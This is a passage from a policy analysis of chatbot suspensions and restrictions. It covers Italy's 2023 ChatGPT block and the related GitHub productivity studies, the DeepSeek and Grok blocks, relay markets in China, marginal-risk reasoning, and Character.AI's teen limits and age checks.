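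| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register, and show it to existing users on their return | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages, and a pop-up for existing users |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the ground for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest as the ground |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
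| 7. Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Turned away those who said they were under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. Plan proper age checks and begin them by 30 September | 31 May for the plan | Proposed several methods in May and chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the authority | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing the content |

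On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and the service returned the same day. Fortune (2023) quoted the company as saying of its Italian users, "We are excited to welcome them back." According to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023), the authority said that OpenAI had made the new information available across Europe and, in some cases, beyond.

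The authority accepted a weaker age requirement than it had asked for. In its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI instead admitted anyone over 13 who said that a parent had agreed, and a younger child could sign up by entering a false date of birth.

In the autumn, OpenAI introduced checks for Italian users that were harder to fool. Users could scan an identity document, authorise a tiny temporary charge on a credit card, or have Yoti estimate their age from a selfie. Yoti's estimates were off by 1.79 years on average, which is accurate enough to tell a nine-year-old from an adult but not to reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

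The authority also accepted that OpenAI could not make ChatGPT accurate. When somebody complains of a false statement, the company tries to correct the model by training it further, and if that fails, it stops the chatbot from giving information about that person. People who don't complain still have to put up with errors. The concession was sensible because no chatbot in 2023 could have passed an accuracy test. If the authority had insisted on one, its suspension would have become a permanent withdrawal, as Sutcliffe's recall probably would have.

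### The fine and what became of it

The authority continued its investigation after the service returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58% of the company's worldwide revenue for 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign.

The fine included €9 million for OpenAI's failings over legal basis, information and age checks, and €5.68 million for the May 2023 campaign, which the authority had rejected because OpenAI ran it without agreement. Only €320,000, about 2% of the total, was for failing to tell the Italian authority about the leak that began the case. The authority rated this failing as minor. OpenAI had told the Irish regulator within 72 hours and assumed that it would pass the news on.

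The authority's finding on training data was narrower than the original complaint might suggest. It found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before it started training, but it did not rule that companies may never train models on public web pages. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, had not expected a popular consumer service, and had begun the necessary paperwork in January 2023. The authority answered that the law applies whether or not a product succeeds. The authority had the better argument, because a company that waits for success before checking its legal duties leaves its first users unprotected.

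OpenAI also pointed out that it had received no complaints between the launch and the order. This is weak evidence that nobody minded, because few people knew that their data might be in the training text, and non-users had no tool for objecting.

In March 2026 a judge in Rome annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, including the order to run a new campaign. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for its activities across the EU. OpenAI had no such office in March 2023, so any national authority could act on its own territory. The Irish regulator became the lead authority on 15 February 2024, three weeks after Italy opened formal proceedings for the fine. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Italian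 authority should have handed the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision when the Irish regulator became the lead authority.

The judge did not decide OpenAI's nine other objections, including those on training data, privacy notices and age checks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore wrongly states that the ruling "overturns the substance" of the authority's decision. The judge also did not rule on the order of March 2023, which was not the subject of the case. She noted that a national authority may still take provisional measures it considers urgent, but found that this exception could not make the fine lawful.

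### What programmers lost

Programmers are easier to study than most chatbot users because many of them work in public. GitHub, a website where they store and share code, records the time of every change. Three studies compare Italian GitHub users with users in countries that kept ChatGPT. All three use difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

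*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported the earliest results on 20 April, while the block was still in force. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used more data and reported different results. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period.

| Study | GitHub users, all countries | Compared with | Period | Main result |
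|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after, then three more | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | Less experienced users did more and better work; experienced ones did slightly less routine work |
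| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Coding activity fell by 6.4% when access ended; collaboration rose by 9.6% when it returned |

The 50% figure is the most striking of these and the least reliable. It refers to "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a given day, only about 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published one. In Italy this share fell by about 1.2 percentage points, or half, relative to the other countries. But the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

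Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried three broader measures of activity and found no clear change in any. Developers who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure. Only one of the eight comparisons over the first two days was statistically significant. If the eight were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred releases as a measure from the start, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

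The size of the effect is also hard to believe, because the average includes developers who never used ChatGPT. If half of the developers used it, all of those users would have had to stop publishing releases to halve the total. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people lost time looking for ways around the block, but GitHub's records don't show who was doing that.

Their 2024 paper, which they say replaces the earlier one, drops the headline result. With more than four times as many users, they found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, who did slightly less of the routine work of fixing bugs and resolving reported problems. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT. The quality of their work, measured by the share of their proposed code changes that a project's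 owners accepted, also rose.

The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong and beginners were bad at noticing. It cites an analysis of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions, which found that 52% of the answers were incorrect and that readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who loses the tool may write less ambitious code that works. This explanation is plausible for the models of early 2023, but it is weak evidence about current ones, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

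Four days is also too short to tell whether the beginners' gain, which had already begun to shrink, would have lasted. Somebody who can't ask a chatbot may finish an easy task on Monday and get stuck on a hard one the following week. Bonabi and colleagues similarly object that software projects go through rounds of design, coding, testing and feedback, and that a study of a few days can miss most of a round.

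Their own study covers sixteen weeks, including both the loss and the return of access. During the block, Italian developers created fewer projects, contributed less code, and took up new programming languages 8.4% less. After access returned, they spent more effort reviewing and discussing each other's work. Having ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

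A 6.4% fall in output across all developers would mean a much larger fall among those who used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it, their output would have dropped by about 19%, and if only a tenth did, by 64%, which is hard to believe. No one knows the share, but the result is believable only if ChatGPT had spread widely among programmers within four months of its release.

Over a longer period, other causes can also affect the results. Italy had a public holiday on 25 April, during the block, and France did not. In the four weeks after access returned, France had two public holidays that Italy did not. Unless the analysis adjusts for these holidays, a comparison with France would make Italian work appear to fall during the block and rise after it, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Portugal is a better comparison in this respect because it also has a holiday on 25 April.

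The figure for new programming languages is an imperfect measure of learning, because someone can paste a chatbot's code into a project without understanding the language it is written in. GitHub would still record the use of a new language.

### Why the results differ

The three studies use data from the same website and examine the same event, so they disagree partly because they measured developers' work differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky first counted finished releases, and later recorded whether a developer was active at all on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues counted coding activities over weeks. A programmer who makes ten small changes on Monday instead of one large one looks more productive on some of these measures and no different on others.

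The length of the period probably matters most. In the first days, people are annoyed, look for alternatives or put off tasks they wanted help with. Over a month, small delays add up, but people also find other tools. Beginners may have done better for a few days and worse over four weeks, in which case both findings about them would be right. A study could test this by following the same developers day by day through the whole block, using all these measures.

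None of the studies observed who had used ChatGPT, and each measured the loss of one tool while others remained available. GitHub Copilot, an AI program that suggests code as a developer types, kept working in Italy during the suspension, although it also ran on OpenAI's technology. Google did not open Bard to users in the EU until July 2023, although Kreitmeir and Raschky list it among the chatbots that Italians could still use. Italians therefore had fewer alternatives for general questions than the paper implies.

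Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared the share returns of Italian companies that were more and less exposed to generative AI, and found that the more exposed companies did worse during the block. This comparison has the advantage of covering more than programmers. But share prices depend on what investors expect over many years, so they are a poor measure of the work that companies lost in four weeks. Investors may have feared that Italy would go on to restrict other AI services or be hostile to technology companies generally. Bad news about technology companies in the same month could also have lowered the more exposed companies' returns.

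### Getting round the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet connection, which users can disguise. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a computer in another country, so someone in Milan appears to be in Zurich. Tor, a free program, hides where traffic comes from by passing it through a chain of volunteers' computers.

In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked Google searches about VPNs and the number of Tor users in EU countries. They estimated what would have happened in Italy without the block by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match Italy's figures before the block. VPN searches and Tor use in Italy rose significantly above this estimate.

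A search isn't proof of use, however, and nobody knows how many people who installed a VPN went on to open ChatGPT. In 2024 the authors called their evidence on this point "tentative". Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs and other chatbots could have distorted their results and concluded that this was unlikely. The two findings are compatible, because VPN use can rise sharply from a low level and still involve only a small part of ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

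Companies that sell or review VPNs announced much larger increases in Italian demand. These figures deserve little weight. The companies profit from the publicity, and a large percentage rise means little unless we know how many customers there were before. The figures also can't show why the new customers wanted a VPN.

Evasion matters more for some of the authority's aims than for others. A fifteen-year-old who knew how to use a VPN could still reach ChatGPT, so the suspension did not protect them. But OpenAI had just as much reason to meet the conditions, because it still wanted to serve Italy openly and avoid a fine.

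### What four weeks in 2023 can tell us about today

Few Italians had come to depend on ChatGPT when it was suspended. By the second week, the authority had announced that the service could return by the end of the month. People who expect a tool back soon can postpone a task and have little reason to retrain, hire someone or buy a replacement.

A block of similar length today would probably disrupt far more work at first, because so many more people rely on chatbots. But a user who lost one chatbot could now switch to several others of similar quality. The Italian results don't show which effect would be larger, so it would be a mistake to multiply a 6.4% loss by the number of today's users or to assume that everyone would recover within two days.

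The Italian data cannot be used to estimate some effects of a year-long withdrawal. Over a year, some people would relearn old skills, some businesses would move the affected work abroad, and others would never adopt the technology. Hardly any of this had time to happen in four weeks.

The studies also estimate only what programmers lost, not what anybody gained from the suspension, such as a child being spared a disturbing conversation. They do not cover people who used ChatGPT to write letters in a second language or to understand a medical report. Programmers were among the earliest and heaviest users, so they may have lost more than most people, but they were also among the best equipped to get round a block.

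### Whether the block was needed

The authority wanted OpenAI to comply with data-protection law, so the suspension should be judged mainly by the changes it obtained. Some of these changes had begun before the suspension. Since the launch, users had been able to keep their conversations out of training by writing to OpenAI's support staff, and since February 2023 they had also been able to use an online form. OpenAI had drafted an assessment of its legal basis by 24 February and revised its privacy policy on 14 March. The authority's conditions on these points mostly produced clearer wording and easier-to-find links.

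OpenAI made other changes only after the order. It confirmed to the authority that it had offered non-users no way to object to training until the authority intervened. Until then, it had also not asked users their age or published a privacy notice for people whose data it had taken from the web. These changes were real but modest gains, and some of them extended to Europeans outside Italy. An objection form helps only people who have heard of it, so the authority wanted a campaign on radio and television, but the campaign never took place in the form it had requested.

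OpenAI's record of meeting the conditions hints at how much the block contributed. The company reported meeting all seven conditions for its return within 17 days, before the deadline. Of the two due after the service was back, it largely met the one on age checks and failed the one on the campaign. OpenAI said it had no marketing department and had misunderstood what the authority wanted, which may be true. But it would surely have taken more care to agree on the text if the block had still been in force.

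The fine came 19 months after the order, and a court annulled it 16 months later, so OpenAI ended up owing nothing. A regulator relying on the fine alone would have obtained very little by 2026. OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and was answering questions from many data-protection authorities at once. Blocking the service ensured that OpenAI dealt with the Italian authority's questions first.

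The authority did not have to begin with a block. The law also allowed it to order specific changes while the service continued, and it used that power on 11 April. It could have sent the same list on 30 March with a deadline of 30 April, and warned that it would stop the processing if OpenAI missed the deadline. Within days of the block, the company offered to meet, and it had already begun work on several of the points, so it would probably have satisfied most of the conditions under that warning. Italians would then have kept the service in April. The service would have run for another month without age checks, but the authority could have shortened that period by demanding the age gate within a week.

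The threat might not have worked, because a company may doubt that a regulator will carry one out. After April 2023, OpenAI had no reason to doubt that Italy's regulator would.

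## Whether removing one chatbot removes the danger

Even if a regulator carries out its threats, it may achieve little if people can still get what the chatbot gave them. Opponents of withdrawal often say that a ban would not work, which can mean any of three things. The first is evasion, where people keep using the same chatbot despite the block. The second is substitution, where they switch to another tool that does the same thing. The third is copying, where someone else has the model and can run it after its developer has switched it off.

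A researcher can establish evasion only by counting use of the blocked chatbot inside the blocked area, ideally from the company's own records. Interest in VPNs rose in Italy during the 2023 suspension, but this is only weak evidence of evasion. Establishing substitution requires following the same people before and after the block and checking that the new tool does the same harm. A million people switching chatbots is evidence about hacking only if the new one helps hackers as readily as the old one did. Copying is the easiest to check, because it mostly depends on whether the developer has published the weights.

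How much each claim matters depends on the harm. If a company sends its users' conversations abroad without permission, blocking its service ends the transfers for everyone who doesn't evade the block, whatever they use next. Copies may even help, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to send their data to anyone. But if ten models can all write a convincing fraudulent email, a criminal who loses access to one can still use the others.

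If a chatbot gives distressed users dangerous replies, such as encouraging their delusions, withdrawing it makes those who switch to a rival safer only if the rival doesn't do the same.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives the standard account of marginal risk in this debate. For open-weight models, this is how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An open model that explains something about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

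Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates how much of the harm already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that six were incomplete. They concluded only that these studies had not shown that open models made the dangers worse, not that the dangers were imaginary.

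Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but the new models let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose. Both judgements date from February 2024, and the researchers expected the risks to change as models improved.

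Applying this idea to a withdrawal means comparing the chatbot with whatever its users could switch to the next day. The comparison mattered for Claude Fable 5 because other models turned out to match it. But it can't decide a case by itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also deals with deliberate misuse, so it leaves out the distressed user who receives bad advice.

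*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of harm and examines a claim by some AI companies that lowering their own safeguards does little damage once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For misuse, the claim is true only if criminals know about the rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that all three conditions usually hold. A criminal may know only about the famous chatbot, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

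When a company withdraws a chatbot, a criminal who has never heard of the alternatives, or can't get them to work, does not switch to another one. For accidents, Williams and colleagues expect harm to grow with the number of people exposed to a risky model, so a withdrawal helps to the extent that those people stop using chatbots or move to safer ones. However, their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how many people switch.

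### Risk that rises step by step

Limits on marginal risk can still let total risk grow when the baseline keeps moving. Suppose a regulator accepts any new model that is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Ten releases, each at that limit, would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level, yet each company could truthfully say that it added only 10%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes this objection to "post-AI" baselines, which consist of other recent models, and asks developers to say whether they are comparing a model with these or with a world that lacks modern AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing each open-weight release with the last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

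Other industries set fixed limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. An airline could hardly justify a looser limit by pointing to a competitor's worse safety record.

If ten chatbots can each do the same harm, each company can correctly say that removing only its own would change nothing. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

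The objection is a good one, but it doesn't make removing a single chatbot any more effective. A regulator should predict what one withdrawal will achieve by comparing the chatbot with the other tools now available, but needs a fixed limit or a pre-AI baseline to judge whether society should tolerate the total risk. If the total is too high and the tools are interchangeable, the regulator should act against all of them.

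A ban on a whole class of tools leaves fewer legal substitutes than a ban on one product. The European Union's ban on apps that generate sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026, and the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *Ue, entra in vigore il divieto di app che generano deepfake* (2026). A class-wide ban is much harder to design for general chatbots, because their harmful and harmless uses depend on the same abilities.

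### Who switches

In the earlier example, a regulator had to decide whether to suspend a new chatbot that might have a hidden fault. Suspension was assumed to end both the chatbot's benefits and its harms. Over four weeks without monitoring, the expected benefit was $40 million and the expected harm was $80 million.

Now suppose the chatbot has a weakness that criminals can exploit and that other chatbots share. The table shows how the effect of removing the chatbot depends on what share of each kind of use moves elsewhere.

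| What happens | Benefit, $ million | Expected harm, $ million | Net, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service stays up | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| Suspension; nobody switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspension; 70% of harmful use moves, but no ordinary use | 0 | 56 | −56 |
| Suspension; 70% of both moves | 28 | 56 | −28 |
| Suspension; 70% of ordinary use and 20% of harmful use moves | 28 | 16 | +12 |

If 70% of the harmful use moves to other tools while ordinary users lose the service, the suspension leaves $56 million of expected harm and no benefit, which is worse than the $40 million net loss from doing nothing. If ordinary users switch just as readily, the suspension is again the better choice, even though the same harm continues. If no ordinary use moves, suspension is better only when less than half of the harmful use moves.

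Opponents of a ban therefore have to show that the people doing harm would switch more readily than everyone else, not just that many people would switch. This is plausible for professional criminals, who have money at stake, but less so for a teenager who makes a cruel picture of a classmate because the tool is already on his phone.

The replacement tool may also have weaker safeguards. If each harmful use that moves to it does 50% more damage as a result, the $56 million becomes $84 million, and the suspension has increased the harm. The first company also can no longer see what these users are doing, so it can't block their accounts or warn the police.

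### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Two countries acted against DeepSeek's chatbot within three weeks of each other in early 2025, both over personal data. Italy's data-protection authority wrote to the Chinese company on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data-protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the authority found that the app was gone but the website still worked. It noted that new users might have trouble registering.

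The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. The authority objected that the company had not properly answered its questions, published its privacy policy only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and had no representative in the EU. Unlike the first ChatGPT order, this one came from the authority's full membership. It set no end date and listed no conditions for a return. DeepSeek's only reported change was the removal of the app, which came before the order.

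DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea from 15 February, but its website remained open, as ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025) noted. The country's privacy regulator later said that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched in January, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). Downloads resumed on 28 April, after 72 days.

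By then DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean, and users could refuse to let it send their data to several companies in China and the United States. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that DeepSeek had accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations. The regulator still considered the company free to return.

People in South Korea could keep using DeepSeek through its website, which was open to everyone, so the suspension cannot have prevented many of the data transfers that prompted it. Its value lay almost entirely in what DeepSeek agreed to change. The South Korean regulator had leverage because the company evidently wanted to be in the country's app stores. The Italian authority had much less because DeepSeek denied having entered the Italian market at all.

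DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can build products on them. An order against DeepSeek's own app does not affect those products. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The ban includes apps built on DeepSeek's AI, according to *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026). A government can enforce such a rule on computers it owns, but enforcing it for everyone in the country would be far harder.

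### Grok in three countries

In January 2026, three governments blocked Grok because it was producing sexual images of people without their consent. Users of X had been getting it to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into such images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

The blocks were short. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access before the end of January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. While the blocks were in place, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The three governments were not solely responsible for this change, because regulators in Britain and elsewhere were also pressing the company.

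Some people could also still reach Grok despite the blocks, because it is built into X, which stayed online. It isn't clear how many did.

Other tools for making such images had existed for years, and Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that some of the models behind them could run on a phone. Grok added little new capability, but it put image-making of this kind in front of millions of people who had never looked for it, inside the network where they could post the result. This suggests that a tool's marginal risk can depend as much on its convenience as on what it can do, and that many of these users would not have looked for a replacement.

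### American chatbots in China

The best measurement of evasion comes from scientific writing. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, had ChatGPT polish thousands of old abstracts and trained a program to distinguish the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". They ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before formal publication. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where the service was legal.

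Scientists who don't write in English at home have more reason to want such help, so demand in China may have been higher. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where OpenAI barred access. They conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science.

The study is strong evidence that many scientists got around the restrictions, but weaker evidence that the restrictions had no effect. China and South Korea differ in more than access to ChatGPT, and nobody knows how many Chinese scientists would have used it if it had been legal. The cleanest comparison covers the ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major public rival. Detected use in computing, physics and related fields was then 2.1 points lower in the restricted countries, with a margin of error of about 2.5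 points. Few papers posted so early can have involved ChatGPT, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one.

Bao and colleagues also point out that scientists may be unusually good at getting around restrictions and unusually motivated to do so, because they need to publish in English. A young teenager using a chatbot out of boredom might give up much sooner.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude is also unavailable in China, but by 2026 commercial relay services were passing customers' questions to foreign models and sending back the answers. In June, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers that these services could lead to privacy breaches and illicit trading in data, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). The authorities took action against the services in August.

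The trade was still growing rapidly two months later, in early October, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). The Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026) retold a report by The Information that six of about thirty tenants in an ordinary Beijing office building sold access to American models. The column's title gives the price as a tenth of the official one. If that is typical, evading the block costs these customers less than legal access would, so the block deters them very little.

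The size of the market is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives that number in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary, and the two may count different things. The October reports show that the August action did not end the trade, but they do not prove that it failed, since the trade might have grown faster without it. The trade ran through many small brokers, so the authorities had no single company that could agree to change its product, as DeepSeek did in South Korea.

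Relays used to evade restrictions can also be used to copy a model. Markovic mentions possible distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A competitor could gain some of a model's abilities this way even if its maker keeps the weights secret, and withdrawing the original afterwards would not remove those abilities from the competitor's model.

### The case for an imperfect block

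Supporters of restriction can accept most of this evidence, because a block can be worthwhile without stopping everyone if it stops enough people. Bao and colleagues cite research suggesting that bans rarely end digital piracy but can make it troublesome enough to discourage casual users. Nobody has yet measured this properly for chatbots. A good study would compare heavy and occasional users before and after a block, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

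Even in matters of life and death, people do not always switch to a substitute. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced the poisonous gas in its homes with a safer kind, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third, because many people in a crisis did not turn to another method. A chatbot is very different from a gas supply, but this is a reason not to assume that all of a harm will move elsewhere.

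Friction therefore works better against harms that people do on impulse or come across by accident than against harms that people plan. It might protect a lonely teenager from a chatbot that encourages his despair, but it would barely slow down a gang of professional fraudsters.

A block can also win concessions from the company even if some users get around it, as Italy's did in 2023 and South Korea's did in 2025. Once the company changes its chatbot, those users get the changed version too. For example, when X stops Grok from undressing people in photographs, and the change applies everywhere, users can't avoid it by disguising their location.

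In the worked example, suppose the regulator suspends the service for one week, and the company uses that time to stop criminals from exploiting it. If 70% of the harmful use still moves elsewhere for all four weeks, the expected harm is $56 million, but ordinary users get three weeks of benefit, worth $30 million. The net loss is $26 million, compared with $56 million for a four-week suspension. If the company had made the same change on the first day without a suspension, the net loss would have been $16 million.

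## Restrictions short of withdrawal

In the last example, the loss was smallest when the company fixed the fault while keeping the service up. Many governments and companies now aim to do something similar by keeping the chatbot running but limiting who may use it, for what, or with which features. Microsoft did this in 2023 when it capped the length of Bing's conversations.

### The least restrictive measure

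The principle behind such limits is proportionality: choose the least restrictive measure that deals with the harm. European courts use it to review what governments do, usually by asking four questions:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Can it advance that aim?
3. Would a milder measure achieve the aim equally well?
4. Do the benefits justify the burden on the people affected?

A withdrawal can pass the third test even when a milder measure would prevent most of the harm. Suppose that withdrawing a chatbot would prevent 100 serious injuries a year and take the service from ten million people, while removing one feature would prevent 80 injuries and affect only 200,000 people. The withdrawal passes because removing the feature is less effective. The fourth test is whether preventing another 20 injuries a year justifies taking the chatbot from the other 9.8 million users, and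 people who accept all these figures could still disagree about that.

In December 2025, 42 American state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies asking for safety tests, warnings and audits, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislature. They treated withdrawal as a last resort, and wanted each company to have a working recall procedure in case it "cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs".

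Critics of chatbots object that limits are too weak, because users evade them and the company that caused the problem usually enforces them. Ordinary users object that limits are too broad and affect people who were doing no harm. Both objections can apply to the same poorly targeted limit. For example, an age check may admit a 14-year-old who lies about her birthday and shut out a 40-year-old who won't let a company scan her face.

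Limits on particular uses are easy to write but hard to enforce. Scribner reported that Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently and that Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers. A general chatbot can avoid calling itself a therapist and still spend hours discussing a user's despair.

### Character.AI and the under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, which several families had sued, announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025). The change affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Until the deadline, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to reduce gradually. Afterwards, they could still read their old chats and make images, videos and stories.

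Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is the best argument for such a broad rule. A filter is a milder way to stop a character from saying something sexual to a child, but it can't prevent any harm that comes from spending hours every day with a companion that is always available and never gets annoyed. To prevent that, the company has to limit the chats themselves. The statement doesn't establish that such use is harmful, however, and Character.AI also had a commercial reason to remove the users whose families were most likely to sue.

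Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised Character.AI's age limit, but others doubted that the company could identify minors and pointed to harms among adults. Most of the November 2025 lawsuits against OpenAI concerned adults, whom an age limit would not have protected. One was a 23-year-old in Texas who allegedly exchanged messages with ChatGPT for four hours before he died by suicide.

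Some minors probably stayed on Character.AI. A study of its young users, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), describes the age rules as weakly enforced and easy to evade by giving a false age. Its evidence that young people still get in is anecdotal and rests partly on the many Character.AI conversations they share on TikTok. These posts don't prove how old the user was or when the chat took place.

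Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, probably by teenagers. Some posters felt that age limits took away something that helped them cope, and others feared having to scan their faces. Users also described dependence, lost friendships, trouble at school, and grief when a companion changed or disappeared, even though they knew it was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common these experiences are.

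Counting deaths is a poor way to measure whether the rule made teenagers safer. Suppose seven in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. Among two million teenage users, that would be 140 deaths, and the number would typically vary by about 12 from year to year by chance. Even if the rule were remarkably successful and prevented a tenth of these deaths, the fall of 14 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Researchers could learn more by surveying users just under and just over 18 about sleep, loneliness and distress, before and after the change, because the two groups are nearly the same age but only the younger one lost its chats.

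### How a company works out someone's age

Character.AI first estimated users' ages from the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. It planned to combine its own model with checks by outside companies such as Persona (Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*). Every available method mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults, though not equally often.

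| Method | A minor it can miss | An adult it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date of birth | Anyone who lies | Someone who mistypes the year |
| Age signal from the phone or computer | A child on a parent's device | A parent on a child's device |
| Estimate from behaviour | A teenager who writes like an adult | A teacher who chats about exams |
| Estimate from a selfie | A 17-year-old who looks 20 | A 20-year-old who looks 17 |
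| Identity document | A child who borrows one | Someone who has none or refuses to show it |

Namvarpour and colleagues' study incidentally shows how well a program can guess age from text. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify Reddit posts by people aged 13 to 17 from clues such as references to parents, teachers and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of those classed as teenagers' and wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the rest. These rates are uncertain because nobody had verified the posters' real ages.

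At the same rates, the program would catch 1.48 million minors and miss 520,000 if it screened 20 million users, two million of them minors. It would also flag about 290,000 adults, roughly one in six of the people it flagged. A company that can read months of conversations should do better than a program reading a single post. But it would still face a trade-off, because a stricter setting that misses fewer minors will flag more adults.

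Age checks sometimes miss children who haven't tried to evade them. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of children under a social media ban, one child had given TikTok their real age and "wasn't affected at all". Many of the children thought the companies were enforcing the ban only superficially. Although chatbots differ from social media, chatbot companies use similar checks and have the same reason not to look too hard for customers they would have to turn away.

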